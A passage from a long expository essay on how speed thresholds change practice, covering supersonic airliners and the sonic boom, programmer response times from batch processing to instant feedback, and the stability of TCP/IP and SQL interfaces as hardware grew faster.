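Marchetti imagined applying the same logic to whole continents. A magnetic train would run from Casablanca to Paris through a tunnel with most of the air pumped out. It would accelerate at half the acceleration of gravity for the first half of the distance and brake at the same rate for the second. The trip would take about 20 minutes, so a woman could work in Paris and cook dinner for her children in Casablanca. Such a trip takes 2√(d/a), where d is the distance and a the acceleration. Over 1,900 kilometres, the top speed would be about 11,000 kilometres an hour.

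Real passengers on that route fly at less than a tenth of this speed. In *Slow Forward*, Bodanis (2006) used the Boeing 747 as an example of how little technology had changed, since it still carried people at around 600 miles an hour more than thirty years after its design. The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, was nearly as fast. Yet airlines carried about 300 million passengers in 1970 and more than 4 billion in 2019. Speeds barely rose, so they can't explain this growth, and cheaper seats are a better explanation.

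The speed of sound is the main obstacle. Air speeds up as it passes over a wing, so part of the flow becomes supersonic while the aircraft is still below Mach 1. Shock waves then form on the wing and drag rises steeply. Better wings have slightly raised the speed at which this happens, and airliners cruise just below it, at about Mach 0.85.

An aircraft with enough thrust can fly past this point, but it needs far more fuel. In level flight, lift equals weight, so drag is the weight divided by the lift-to-drag ratio. That ratio is about 17 for a 747 and was about 7 at Mach 2 for Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner. Moving a tonne of Concorde a given distance therefore took about 2.4 times as much work as moving a tonne of 747.

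The last obstacle is noise on the ground. Shock waves form along the whole length of a supersonic aircraft and merge on the way down into two sharp rises in pressure, one from the nose and one from the tail, which people hear as a sonic boom. According to a proposal by the US aviation regulator, *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (FAA, 2026), test flights over the public in the 1960s and 1970s caused a strong backlash. In 1973 the FAA banned civil flight above Mach 1 over the United States because researchers could not identify a level of boom that people would accept.

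A faster aircraft also shortens a passenger's whole trip by a smaller proportion than it shortens the flight, because the time on the ground stays the same. Suppose a trip takes three hours in the air and three on the ground, including travel to and from the airports, security and waiting. Doubling the aircraft's speed cuts the trip from six hours to four and a half, a saving of 25%. By Amdahl's law, even an instantaneous flight would only halve the total. With the same time on the ground, doubling the speed saves 12.5% of the trip on a one-hour flight and 35% on a seven-hour flight. Passengers therefore gain most from speed on long routes, where it is hardest to carry enough fuel. Concorde, for example, could cross the Atlantic without stopping but not the Pacific.

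### Concorde and its successors

Concorde carried its first passengers in 1976 and flew from New York to London in three and a half hours, about half the usual time. With three hours on the ground each way, a return trip took 13 hours instead of 20. That left 11 hours of the day for business rather than four, so a day trip across the Atlantic became reasonable for people who could pay. In 1973, a prototype had followed the Moon's shadow across Africa and kept a group of astronomers inside a total solar eclipse for 74 minutes, which no slower aircraft could have done. Observers on the ground got about seven minutes at most.

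Concorde crossed a threshold by the test of new tasks, but few people needed the tasks it made possible. National Geographic's *Supersonic Flight Didn't End With Concorde. It's (Quietly) Coming Back* (2026) describes most of its flights as half-empty. Fuel costs helped push fares well above first class, and because of the noise, it could fly at supersonic speed only over the sea. The airlines retired it in 2003, after a fatal crash in 2000 and the fall in air travel that followed the September 2001 attacks.

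Two projects are now trying to deal with the sonic boom. Boom Supersonic, an American company, plans to fly over land just faster than sound, slowly enough that the boom never reaches the ground. The method, called Mach cutoff, works because sound travels faster in warm air. In a standard atmosphere, sound travels at about 295 metres a second in the cold air at cruising height and 340 near the ground. Shock waves bend upward as they descend into warmer air. If the aircraft is flying slower than the speed of sound near the ground, the waves turn back before they reach the ground. In still air the limit is 340/295, or about Mach 1.15, and wind and temperature shift it. The company gives a range of Mach 1.1 to 1.3, and its small test aircraft, the XB-1, has flown faster than sound six times without an audible boom.

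Mach 1.15 is only about 35% faster than an ordinary airliner. At that speed, the three-hour flight would take 2 hours 13 minutes, which would shorten the six-hour trip by 13%.

NASA's X-59 uses a very long nose and an unusual shape to weaken the sonic boom at its source, which could allow higher speeds over land. It first flew faster than sound on 5 June 2026 (NASA, *Supersonic!*, 2026) and reached its planned test conditions of Mach 1.4 and 55,000 feet later that month (Ryan, *NASA X-59 Hits Planned Supersonic Test Conditions*, 2026). Witnesses described a "quiet thump" to National Geographic. Bernd Liebhardt, who studies supersonic airliners at the German Aerospace Center, doubts that the design can deal with the stronger booms an aircraft makes when it accelerates or turns.

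Following a presidential order of June 2025, the American regulator, the FAA, has proposed to replace the 1973 ban on civil supersonic flight over land with a limit on the pressure that reaches the ground, 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom was nearly 2 pounds per square foot. The limit suits Mach cutoff, but the agency would not yet allow a softened boom like the X-59's if it exceeded that level. According to Knobbe Martens' *Supersonic Flight Could Return to the U.S. Soon* (2026), the FAA published the proposal on 2 July 2026 and took comments until 17 August. It had issued no final rule by late November. Manufacturers also need standards for noise at take-off and landing, which the FAA has left to a later rule. The UN's aviation agency does not expect to finish an international standard for quieter booms until 2031.

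Boom Supersonic's planned airliner, Overture, would carry 60 to 80 passengers at Mach 1.7 over the sea and take about four hours from New York to London. The company promises fares similar to today's business class. It had to develop its own engine after Rolls-Royce left the project in 2022, and first ran the engine's core in November 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time*). According to InternetUA's *Повернення надзвукової авіації* (2026), the company will first use the same core in gas turbines that power AI data centres, to earn money and prove the core's reliability, and a test of the full engine is due in mid-2027.

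Boom is aiming for a first commercial flight in 2030. Forecast International's *Boom Supersonic* (2025) had already judged that service would probably slip further into the 2030s. In October 2026, Scott Kirby, the chief executive of United Airlines, one of Overture's customers, said of Boom's earlier 2029 target, "It's not going to happen in '29" (EconoTimes, *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic's Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target*, 2026).

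## Programming with immediate response

Airliners have hardly got faster since about 1960, but programmers can now find out whether a program works in a few seconds instead of about a day, a speed-up of more than ten thousand times. They work quite differently as a result, though the estimated increases in their output are far smaller than the speed-up.

### One run a day

In batch processing, programmers handed in their programs on punched cards, and operators ran the jobs one after another. According to the Computer History Museum's note on Awad's *Cartoon diagram of a typical mainframe job* (1968), much computing worked this way from the 1950s until well into the 1970s. Fisk's *Programming With Punched Cards* describes a new programmer who leaves his handwritten sheets in a basket and collects the punched cards the next day, and only then can he submit the program to be run.

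Rudd Canaday describes an extreme case in *Building Software Then and Now*. His team in New Jersey was writing a time-sharing system for a computer that had not arrived, so they ran their programs on a similar machine at MIT. They prepared their cards by 5 p.m., and two of them took a night flight to Boston and flew back by morning. The trip was faster than the usual wait of 24 to 48 hours. A student at Stony Brook in 1976 waited an hour for each run, or much longer when an assignment was due the next day. The student once took six hours to find a numeral 1 typed in place of a capital letter, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2023).

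If a program has ten errors, and each one stops the run before it reaches the next, the programmer needs ten runs to find them all. At one run a day, that takes two working weeks, so it made sense to go through the program on paper first, working out by hand what each line would do.

Time-sharing removed most of the wait without a faster processor. The computer ran each user's program for a fraction of a second in turn, so everyone at a teletype seemed to have the machine to themselves. Moving programs in and out of memory used some of the computer's capacity, which critics considered wasteful. Many of them also expected programmers to become lazy and careless.

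### When trying is quicker than thinking

Suppose a programmer has found five possible corrections for a fault, each equally likely to be right. She can study the program for 20 minutes, work out which one is right and confirm it with a single run. Or she can try them one after another, which takes three runs on average. If a run takes w minutes, trying is quicker when

3w < 20 + w

which means when w is below ten minutes. With overnight runs, trying takes three days on average and thinking takes one. With ten-second runs, trying takes half a minute and thinking takes twenty.

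The programmer's best method depends on the ratio of the wait for a run to the time needed to think the problem through. In this example, the best method changes when that ratio falls below one half, so cutting the wait from twelve minutes to eight would change it, even though the much larger cut from twenty hours to two would not.

Other practices have thresholds too. Someone who makes 200 small edits a day can't run a ten-minute set of tests after each one, because the tests would take 33 hours. A five-second set would take 17 minutes in total. A team that finishes testing each release before starting the next can put out one release in an eight-hour day if the tests take eight hours, and 48 if they take ten minutes.

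### Online against offline

In *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programing Performance* (1966), Sackman, Erikson and Grant reported what they believed were the first controlled experiments on the question. They worked at the System Development Corporation, a California contractor for the US Defense Department.

In the main experiment, twelve programmers with an average of seven years' experience each wrote two programs. One interpreted algebraic equations that a user typed in, and the other found the only path through a maze of 20 by 20 cells. Six programmers, chosen at random, debugged the algebra program online and the maze program offline, and the other six did the reverse. Offline, a programmer gave written instructions to a member of staff and got the result two hours later. All twelve wrote their first versions away from the machine, so the experiment compared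 only debugging.

In a smaller experiment, nine trainees wrote a sorting routine and solved a puzzle with marked cubes. In the offline condition, they had to log out after every run and wait for a free teletype, usually for minutes rather than hours. The averages were as follows.

| | Hours online | Hours offline | Processor seconds online | Processor seconds offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (experienced) | 34.5 | 50.2 | 1,266 | 907 |
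| Maze (experienced) | 4.0 | 12.3 | 229 | 191 |
| Sorting (trainees) | 0.7 | 4.7 | 11 | 109 |
| Cubes (trainees) | 9.2 | 13.6 | 290 | 875 |

Working online took less time in all four cases, but the evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. Among the experienced programmers, the difference in raw hours was not statistically significant. It became significant at the 0.025 level only after the experimenters took the square roots of the hours, to reduce the influence of extreme values, and adjusted for how quickly each person had written the code.

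The hours also included the two-hour waits. Eight waits would add about as much as the 15.7-hour gap on the algebra program, and four would add about as much as the 8.3-hour gap on the maze, so the main experiment may have measured little except waiting. The trainees' results are better evidence that an immediate answer helps in other ways, because their gain was considerably larger than the time they spent waiting for a teletype. Sackman and colleagues suggested that people who worked without interruption did not have to remind themselves of the problem before each run.

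The experienced programmers used more processor time online, and the report suggests that they did so deliberately, using trial and error to save themselves effort. The calculation with five corrections would predict this, but the difference in processor time could easily have been due to chance.

In 1967 the computer scientist Butler Lampson published *A Critique of "An Exploratory Investigation of Programmer Performance"*, which discussed an earlier report of the main experiment. Lampson pointed out that the online system was far from immediate. After any change to the source text, the programmer had to translate the whole program into machine code again, which took 10 to 15 minutes at the teletype for a program the size of the algebra program. Better systems of the time could handle a changed line in about ten seconds. The experiment therefore often compared a two-hour wait with a ten-minute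 one, and Lampson thought it left open whether working online was any better than getting results back in five minutes.

Lampson also saw a case, within limits, for the maxim "Don't think, compute," and the prices he gave show why trial and error could save money. A comparable computer cost about $350 an hour and a programmer at least $10. At those rates, debugging the average algebra program online took $345 of the programmer's time and $123 of computing, compared with $502 and $88 offline. If the hours spent waiting were really lost, working online saved $157 of labour for $35 of extra computing.

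The best-known result compared individual programmers and had little to do with time-sharing. The slowest programmer took 170 hours to debug the algebra program and the fastest took six, a ratio of 28 to 1. According to the blog The Shape of Code, the figure spread after a widely read journal printed it in 1968. Prechelt (1999) showed in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading* that the ratio mixes people working online with people working offline, and that separating them lowers it to 14 to 1. Three of the twelve programmers had also used assembly language, which is much closer to machine code, instead of the recommended language. Leaving them out lowers the ratio to 9.5 to 1. In data from 61 experiments, Prechelt found that a typical programmer in the slower half took about twice as long as one in the faster half.

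Even a twofold difference between programmers is larger than the average gain from working online on the algebra program, so groups of six were too small to measure that gain well. The experiment also stopped timing once a program passed its tests. As Dickey noted in *Programmer Variability*, citing Gerald Weinberg, the experiment did not account for program quality, so it could not show whether trial and error made programmers careless.

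### Waits of less than a second

IBM later studied much shorter waits. According to *The Cost of Latency in eCommerce* (2013), Doherty and Thadhani's 1982 IBM brochure, *The Economic Value of Rapid Response Time*, disputed the usual view that a delay of up to two seconds did no harm because the user was thinking about the next step anyway.

Thadhani had found that programmers completed about 180 commands an hour when the computer took three seconds to respond, and 371 when it took 0.3 seconds. This is a much larger gain than Amdahl's law would predict. At 180 commands an hour, each command takes 20 seconds, three for the computer and 17 for the user. If users had still taken 17 seconds, the faster computer would have raised the rate to 208, a gain of 16%. The rate rose by 106% because users also became faster, taking only 9.4 seconds per command. Doherty and a colleague, Richard Kelisky,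 thought that people keep a short sequence of actions in mind, and that a delay disrupts it, forcing them to work it out again.

But the amount of work in a command varies. People who get instant answers may issue smaller commands and think less before each one, and a difficult command may both run slowly and need more thought beforehand.

Figures from the US National Institutes of Health help answer the first objection. Users there issued about 90 commands per session whether the computer was fast or slow. When it was overloaded and took an average of four seconds to respond, sessions lengthened from 32 minutes to 48. Ninety waits of four seconds come to six minutes, so at least ten of the extra sixteen minutes came from something else. Users may have worked more slowly, but each session also included two batch jobs, which an overloaded computer would have run more slowly.

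The most controlled tests took place at four IBM laboratories, where engineers practised a circuit-wiring task and then did it with different computer response times. Cutting the response time from 0.6 seconds to 0.25 reduced the average time to complete the task from 82 minutes to 66 at one laboratory and from 36 to 23.5 at another. However, IBM had designed the task so that response time would be the main influence on how long it took, and ordinary programming involves much more thinking.

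A programming team at IBM's site in Portsmouth, England, provided a more realistic case. Its computer's response time fell from 2.3 seconds to 0.84, and the team finished a project in 18.7 programmer-months when IBM had expected 30.8. Testers found 3.0 faults per hundred function points (a measure of a program's size and complexity), compared with 6.9 in the team's previous project. This is evidence against the fear that faster responses make programmers careless. The programmers also tried a wider range of solutions than usual, as one would expect if each trial took less time.

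This was a single team with no comparison group, though, and each member had also received their own terminal. IBM sold the computers that the brochure recommended, and the brochure overstated some of the gains. When five parts forecasters went from 99 commands an hour to 336 in a half-day trial, it reported an increase of 339% instead of the correct 239%.

### What programmers report

More recent evidence comes mainly from programmers' accounts of their own work rather than from measurements. In *Reflections on software performance* (2020), Nelson Elhage wrote about Sorbet, a tool that looks for mistakes in code without running it. At the payments company Stripe, the full set of tests took 10 to 15 minutes, while Sorbet checked all the company's code in under 20 seconds. Programmers therefore ran Sorbet first, and they tolerated it when it wrongly reported mistakes in correct code. Elhage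 believed they would have been much less tolerant if it had taken ten minutes.

Elhage also worked on livegrep, a code-search tool that answers most queries within a tenth of a second. Its users typed a rough query and refined it after looking at the results, instead of composing a precise query at the start.

David Crawshaw described an even smaller threshold in *Fast compilers for fast programs* (2019). Building and testing code normally took him less than 200 milliseconds. When a change raised this to about half a second, he noticed the delay, realised he had just written something slow, and could fix it while the code was still fresh in his mind. He would have ignored an automatic warning the next day. But Crawshaw admitted that he could only guess where the threshold lies, and he gave the Chromium browser as a counterexample. It takes a very long time to build but still runs fast, because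 a large team records the speed of each version and assigns people to fix slowdowns.

A former member of the Apple team behind the Clang Static Analyzer, another tool for finding mistakes, described a series of thresholds in how people respond to waiting in *Soft Orders of Magnitude*. A pause of one or two seconds hardly matters, and people will sit through one of 3 to 20 seconds. During longer waits they check their messages, fetch water, start on other work, go to lunch or go home. Halving a wait from 16 minutes to 8 makes little difference to someone who switches to another task in either case, but halving it from a minute to 30 seconds may keep them at their desk. The thresholds blur for a widely used tool, because projects differ in size and any speed-up will take some users across one.

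Jamie Brandon's *Speed matters* (2021) is about the speed of the programmer rather than the machine. Brandon wrote a text editor in about 100 hours, which seemed a good use of a few weeks. At a tenth of the speed, it would have taken most of a year and not been worth doing. Brandon also argued that someone who tests ten ideas a year instead of one gets 400 attempts in a career instead of 40, and so learns much faster which ideas are good.

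### Ninetyfold in thirty years

Hamming's figures suggest that programmers' output grew modestly compared with computing speed, although one would expect them to produce far more if faster responses changed programming this much. The fastest machines of 1990 were 20 billion times faster than a person with a desk calculator. For programmers, Hamming gave one person's estimate of the improvement over thirty years, which he considered at least plausible.

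| Change in method | Gain | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly language instead of machine code | 2 | 2 |
| The C language instead of assembly language | 3 | 6 |
| Time-sharing instead of batch | 1.5 | 9 |
| The Unix operating system instead of a simple monitor | 1.5 | 12 |
| System quality assurance instead of debugging | 2 | 24 |
| Prototypes instead of top-down design | 1.3 | 30 |
| C++ instead of C | 2 | 60 |
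| Reusing code instead of rewriting it | 1.5 | 90 |

The running totals are rounded, and the factors actually multiply to about 105. A ninetyfold gain in thirty years is 16% a year. By comparison, *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) put the gain in computing per dollar at a factor of a million in thirty years, or 58% a year.

Time-sharing is the only item on the list that directly concerns waiting, and it contributes a factor of 1.5. Faster and cheaper machines also made several of the other items practical. Assemblers and compilers use machine time to do work that programmers once did by hand. Hamming recalled that most programmers rejected them at first as wasteful, when an IBM 701 cost $300 an hour. He had his own programmer write in Fortran, an early high-level language, and that programmer produced almost ten times as much as others with the same effort.

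Hamming explained the gap by saying that "the fundamental bottleneck is the human animal". He wrote this before AI agents could take over the coding. He thought programming was closer to writing novels than to engineering. The only proposal for making programmers more productive that he had faith in was to think before writing the program, which people are tempted to skip when responses are fast.

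### Essence and accident

Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, divided the difficulties of software into essential ones, which belong to the program itself, and accidental ones, which come from the tools of the day. Deciding exactly what a program should do and designing its interlocking parts are essential difficulties. Writing it in machine code is an accidental difficulty, and so is waiting for the results of a run, because the design problem is the same whether they take a second or a day.

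Brooks wrote the time a task takes as

time of task = Σ (frequency)ᵢ × (time)ᵢ

where i runs over the different kinds of work involved. As in Amdahl's law, removing all the accidental work can make programmers ten times as productive only if it takes up at least nine-tenths of the total. Brooks doubted that the share was still so high, and he predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold gain within a decade. He also thought that a computer ten times faster would leave thinking as the main activity of a programmer's day.

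This argument explains quite well why output rose so much less than machine speed. Brooks estimated that people don't notice delays shorter than about 100 milliseconds, and he expected no benefit from faster responses. Going from an overnight run to a tenth of a second is a speed-up of more than 800,000 times. After that, a faster machine helps a programmer only if it is given more work to do.

It explains the size of the past gain less well. If all the improvement came from removing accidental difficulties, a ninetyfold gain means that they originally took up at least 89/90, or about 99%, of programmers' effort. A program that took ninety days would have needed at most one day of design, which is hard to believe. Brooks counted prototypes and the use of existing software as ways of reducing essential work, but removing those two from the list still leaves a factor of 54 and an accidental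 share of 98%. The ninetyfold estimate is probably too high, because some of the improvements must have saved the same hours, and multiplying them counts those hours twice.

Brooks's equation also leaves out how one kind of work affects another. Thadhani's users spent less time on their own part of each exchange when the computer responded faster, and programmers who test a guess instead of reasoning it out run their programs more often and think less before each run. Slow response, an accidental difficulty, can also make the essential work harder, as Brooks himself recognised. He wrote that people forget details while they wait, and that the most serious effect may be losing their grasp of a complex system as a whole.

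Fast responses also made it easier to use the methods Brooks recommended for the essential work. He thought clients could not say precisely what they wanted until they had tried some versions, so he advised showing them prototypes and then adding to a working program bit by bit. Working this way, his student teams could grow much more complex programs in four months than they could build from a complete plan. The method needs many runs, and at one run a day, a hundred trial versions would take twenty working weeks.

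Hamming saw a similar change in laboratory work. His colleague Jack Kane attached a small computer to a cyclotron (a type of particle accelerator) at Brookhaven, so that the results appeared on a screen during the run. If the specimen was off-centre, the experimenters could stop and move it instead of discovering the mistake at the end. Hamming believed this at least doubled the cyclotron's useful output. Bell Laboratories later put small computers in its own laboratories, first to collect data and then to control the equipment, which made many new experiments possible.

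The most radical way round the human bottleneck was to buy software instead of writing it. According to Brooks, companies in the 1960s would not buy standard payroll software because their requirements were too specialised. A firm that had paid $2 million for a computer could afford another $250,000 for a custom program. By the 1980s an office computer cost about $50,000, so a custom program at the old price would have cost five times as much as the machine. Payroll requirements had not become simpler, but firms now bought the standard package and changed their procedures to fit it.

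## Internet protocols and database languages

Computer networks and databases rely on shared rules that users can follow without knowing how the systems work inside, much as firms did with standard payroll packages. Some of these rules have barely changed since about 1980, while the machines that follow them have become thousands or even millions of times faster.

Engineers build such systems in layers, each of which uses the layer below it and serves the layer above. Two layers interact through an interface, a fixed set of rules that doesn't depend on how either layer works inside.

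### What the Internet Protocol does

The Internet Protocol (IP) is a set of rules for sending a small block of data, called a packet, from one computer to another across any number of separate networks. The sender puts the destination's address at the front of the packet, and each router along the way reads the address and passes the packet on. Packets may arrive out of order, arrive twice or never arrive. The IETF's specification, *Internet Protocol* (1981), leaves reliability and ordering to other protocols. *Internet Protocol Specification* (Postel, 1979) had already defined the scope of IP in the same words.

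In 1986 the internet carried data at 56 kilobits per second, according to ESnet's *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet*. Single links in large data centres now carry 400 gigabits per second, about seven million times as much. Sending a 1,500-byte packet took 214 milliseconds then and takes 30 nanoseconds now. Engineers have replaced the cables and routers several times, but a router still reads a packet's address and passes the packet on, with no guarantee that it will arrive.

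Speed did change the meaning of one field in the packet. The "time to live" field gave the number of seconds after which routers should discard a packet, and each router had to subtract at least one, however quickly it worked. Once routers handled packets in far less than a second, the field only counted routers, and the newer version of the protocol, IPv6, calls it the hop limit. IPv6 also has much longer addresses, because the old format allowed only 4.3 billion, too few for the number of computers. That change would have been necessary at any speed.

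### Two numbers that were too small

Most programs need their data to arrive complete and in order. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which runs on top of IP, is designed to do this. TCP software numbers every byte it sends and resends any data that the receiver does not acknowledge. It stores the numbers it uses in fixed-size fields, and two of these fields became too small as links got faster.

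The window field in the TCP header limits how much data a sender may have in transit before it must wait for an acknowledgement. The field has 16 bits, so the largest window is 65,535 bytes. If an acknowledgement takes 100 milliseconds to come back, the sender can transmit at most 65,535 bytes every tenth of a second, or about 5 megabits per second, however fast the link is. A link running at 56 kilobits per second carries only 700 bytes in that time, so links could become more than ninety times faster before the window limited transmission speed. On a 10-gigabit-per-second link, the same connection would use about a two-thousandth of the capacity.

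The other field is the byte counter, which has 32 bits and starts again from zero after 4.3 billion bytes.

| Link speed per second | Bytes in transit (100 ms round trip) | Time until the counter restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 56 kilobits | 700 | 7.1 days |
| 10 megabits | 125,000 | 57 minutes |
| 100 megabits | 1.25 million | 5.7 minutes |
| 1 gigabit | 12.5 million | 34 seconds |
| 10 gigabits | 125 million | 3.4 seconds |
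| 400 gigabits | 5 billion | 0.09 seconds |

If a packet is delayed in a queue, the sender transmits the data again, and the delayed copy may arrive after the counter has gone all the way round. Its number then looks current, so the receiver may insert the old data among the new without detecting an error.

Jacobson, Braden and Borman (1992), in *TCP Extensions for High Performance*, worked out when this becomes possible. Receivers use half the counter's range to tell new data from old, so a connection that sends B bytes per second is safe only if

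2³¹/B > L

where L is the longest time a packet can survive in the network. TCP's designers had assumed two minutes, which puts the threshold at about 143 megabits per second. Speeds could rise 1,800-fold, from 56 kilobits to 100 megabits, without breaking the rule, but the next tenfold increase broke it.

The small window had incidentally protected the counter by limiting how fast a connection could send data. Jacobson and colleagues calculated that a connection across the United States, with a round trip of 60 milliseconds, could send only 1.1 million bytes per second, so it would take about 2,000 seconds to use up half the counter. Enlarging the window removed that protection. The small window had never protected the counter over short distances, because acknowledgements return so quickly. On a 10-kilometre local network running at 100 megabits per second, only 833 bytes are in transit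 at a time, yet a connection uses up half the counter in about three minutes.

### Repairs at the two ends

Engineers fixed both problems without changing the size of either field. The current standard, *TCP Extensions for High Performance* (Borman, Braden and colleagues, 2014), lets each computer name a power of two when a connection opens. The other computer then multiplies the window sizes it receives by that number. Filling a 10-gigabit link with a 100-millisecond round trip takes a window of 125 million bytes, so the multiplier must be at least 2¹¹, or 2,048. The maximum, 2¹⁴, gives a window of about a billion bytes. With the same round trip, this limits a connection to 86 gigabits per second, so a single connection can't fill a 400-gigabit link.

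To address the counter problem, the sender adds a reading of its own clock to every packet. The receiver discards a packet whose reading is older than one it has recently accepted, even if the byte number looks right. With a clock that ticks every millisecond, this works up to about 8 trillion bits per second. The clock reading adds 10 to 12 bytes to TCP's usual 20 bytes of control information, which is hardly worthwhile on a slow link.

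Two computers use these extensions only if both offer them, so a new machine can still communicate with an old one. The routers between them need no change because they can deliver a packet without reading the window or the byte counter.

### The collapse of 1986

Before these limits became pressing, a mismatch of speeds caused a worse failure on the internet. Jacobson's *Congestion Avoidance and Control* reports that in October 1986 the data rate between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32 kilobits per second to 40 bits per second. At that rate, a 500-byte packet gets through every 100 seconds.

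Many computers were on local networks that ran at 10 megabits per second, so they could fill a router's queue almost 180 times as fast as a 56-kilobit link could empty it. As the queue grew, acknowledgements came late, and senders treated the delayed packets as lost and sent them again. If a sender retransmits after every second without an acknowledgement and a packet waits three seconds in the queue, the sender transmits it at least three times, and most of the link's capacity goes to copies. Each retransmission was a response to old information and made the next delay longer.

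In a longer version of the paper, Jacobson and Karels (1988) traced much of the trouble to how TCP had been programmed and found little wrong with the protocol itself. Their remedy was to put a new packet into the network only when an old one had left it. A sender starts with a single packet and adds one to its window for each acknowledgement, which doubles the window every round trip. The sender treats a missing packet as a sign of congestion and cuts the window, then enlarges it by only about one packet per round trip. The new software also estimated how much the round-trip time varied, so that senders stopped resending packets too early.

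This remedy also has a threshold. On a 10-megabit link with a 100-millisecond round trip, a full window is about 83 packets. If a loss halves the window, the sender takes about four seconds to return to full speed. On a 10-gigabit link, the window is 83,000 packets and recovery takes 69 minutes, so even rare losses keep the link half empty. Later methods enlarge the window faster or detect rising delay before any packets are lost. Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* says that relying on delay was quite controversial when Brakmo and Peterson proposed it in 1994, though it later influenced Google's method, BBR.

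### Why QUIC uses the old layers

Google began developing QUIC in 2012 as a replacement for TCP on the web, and the IETF, the internet's standards body, adopted it in 2021. By then, round trips took up most of the time needed to load a small page. A page of 100,000 bytes takes 14 seconds to send at 56 kilobits per second and 8 milliseconds at 100 megabits per second. With a round trip of 100 milliseconds, a browser spends at least 200 milliseconds opening a TCP connection and agreeing on encryption keys, and another 100 requesting the page. QUIC combines the first two steps and saves one round trip. Ignoring the gradual increase in sending rate at the start of a connection, this cuts the loading time by about a third on the fast link and by less than 1% on the slow one.

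Google put QUIC's data inside packets of UDP, a protocol from 1980 that adds little to IP beyond an error check and a number identifying the program at each end. It did not run QUIC directly on top of IP, as TCP does, because many firewalls and home routers block packets from protocols they do not recognise. Google could also update QUIC along with its browser, whereas improvements to TCP can take years to reach users because TCP is part of the operating system. QUIC encrypts most of its control information, partly to prevent equipment along the route from coming to depend on that information.

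### SQL and its engines

Databases have a similar division between a stable interface and changing machinery. In SQL, a language that Donald Chamberlin and Raymond Boyce designed at IBM in the early 1970s, a user describes the result they want, such as all customers who owe more than £1,000. The database engine selects a way to find it, such as reading the whole table or using an index. The engine's makers can change how it stores data without users having to rewrite their queries. Some engines now store each column of a table separately, so they read only 2% of the data for a query that uses two of a hundred equally sized columns.

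Database engines also changed little for a long time. In *The End of an Architectural Era* (2007), Stonebraker, Madden and colleagues pointed out that the leading commercial engines still had essentially the design of System R, an IBM project of the 1970s, although processors had become thousands of times faster and memories thousands of times larger. These engines kept data on disk and ran many transactions at once, so that the processor could work on some while others waited for the disk. They needed locks to keep transactions from interfering with each other, and a log on disk to recover from crashes. With all the data in memory, a typical transaction takes less than a millisecond, so an engine can run transactions one at a time and do without most of the locks.

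To test this, Stonebraker and colleagues built a prototype called H-Store. On a standard benchmark that simulates a supplier's orders and payments, H-Store ran 70,416 transactions per second. A popular commercial engine on the same kind of desktop machine ran 850, even after a specialist had spent several days tuning it.

The 82-fold difference overstates what a customer would have gained. Every type of transaction had to be defined in H-Store in advance, and an expert had arranged the data and the transactions so that no transactions conflicted. H-Store also kept no log on disk, because a second machine was supposed to hold a copy of the data, but the test had no second machine. The commercial engine spent about two-thirds of its time on its log and would have reached about 2,500 transactions per second without it, which reduces the ratio to 28.

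In *OLTP Through the Looking Glass* (2008), some of the same researchers counted the instructions that a conventional engine executed with its data already in memory, to find the source of the waste. About 35% went to managing memory as if it held copies of disk pages, 16% to locks, 14% to shorter-lived locks called latches, and 12% to the log. By Amdahl's law, removing the largest of these would make the engine only about 1.5 times faster, while removing all four would make it more than four times faster. Improving the old design one part at a time therefore brought little gain, which may help explain why it lasted so long.

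Stonebraker and colleagues also wanted to replace SQL, which they called a legacy language with serious flaws. They planned to have programmers write transactions in an extended form of Ruby, a general programming language. But VoltDB, the commercial successor to H-Store, has a new engine and still uses SQL, which programmers embed in transactions written in Java.

### Fast devices behind slow software

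In *OLTP Through the Looking Glass 16 Years Later* (2025), Zhou, Leis and colleagues found that the bottleneck had moved to communication. When VoltDB handled simple requests for single records, it spent less than a quarter of its processor time on transactions. The rest went on passing messages, split about evenly between VoltDB's own networking code and the operating system. An infinitely fast transaction engine would have raised output by only 29%. But communication took only 23% of processor time on the more complex orders-and-payments test, with the transaction's logic running inside the database.

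Engineers at Google had described the general problem in *Attack of the Killer Microseconds* (2017). When a program reads from a disk, it waits several milliseconds, and the operating system gives the processor other work in the meantime. Switching to that work and back takes a few microseconds. If the two switches take 5 microseconds in total, they would add 0.1% to a disk read of 5 milliseconds, but would double the time of a 5-microsecond read from a newer storage device.

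These delays add up. In one experiment, a message and its reply took about 2 microseconds when specialised hardware did everything. Involving software at the far end, waking a sleeping processor, using a full-featured library for remote requests and sending everything through TCP brought the total to nearly 100 microseconds. Suppose an operation takes 5 milliseconds for the device and 98 microseconds for software. Replacing the device with one that takes 2 microseconds makes that step 2,500 times faster, but the whole operation only 51 times faster.

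Programmers could avoid much of the waste by having their programs do other work and check later for the answer, but such programs are harder to write and debug. The Google engineers preferred to keep the simple style, in which a program requests data and waits for it, and to redesign the hardware and operating system beneath it. They expected this to require new kinds of processor. *Taming the killer microsecond* disputes that, reporting that existing processor designs could come close to the speed of ordinary memory after fairly simple changes, such as requesting data early, switching tasks without the operating system and lengthening some hardware queues. Both proposals make their changes below the interface that programmers use.

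### Why interfaces last

Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist, gave a general reason why a change inside one part of a system may not affect the others. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he called a system nearly decomposable if interactions are strong within its parts and weak between them. One of his examples was a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions.

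In a building with two rooms of two cubicles each, heat passes between cubicles in the same room at rate a, and between each cubicle and the other room at a much lower rate b. The temperature difference between two cubicles in a room shrinks as e^(−(2a+b)t), and the difference between the two rooms' averages shrinks as e^(−2bt). If a is 1 per minute and b is 0.01 per minute, the difference between cubicles halves in 21 seconds and the difference between rooms halves in 35 minutes. Increasing a tenfold cuts the 21 seconds to two, but the difference between rooms still takes 35 minutes to halve.

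A faster link speeds up one part of the network, while the software above it still only has to deal with packets that arrive or fail to arrive. The rules of IP include nothing about link speed, but TCP was more sensitive to it because its designers had chosen the sizes of its fields with certain speeds in mind.

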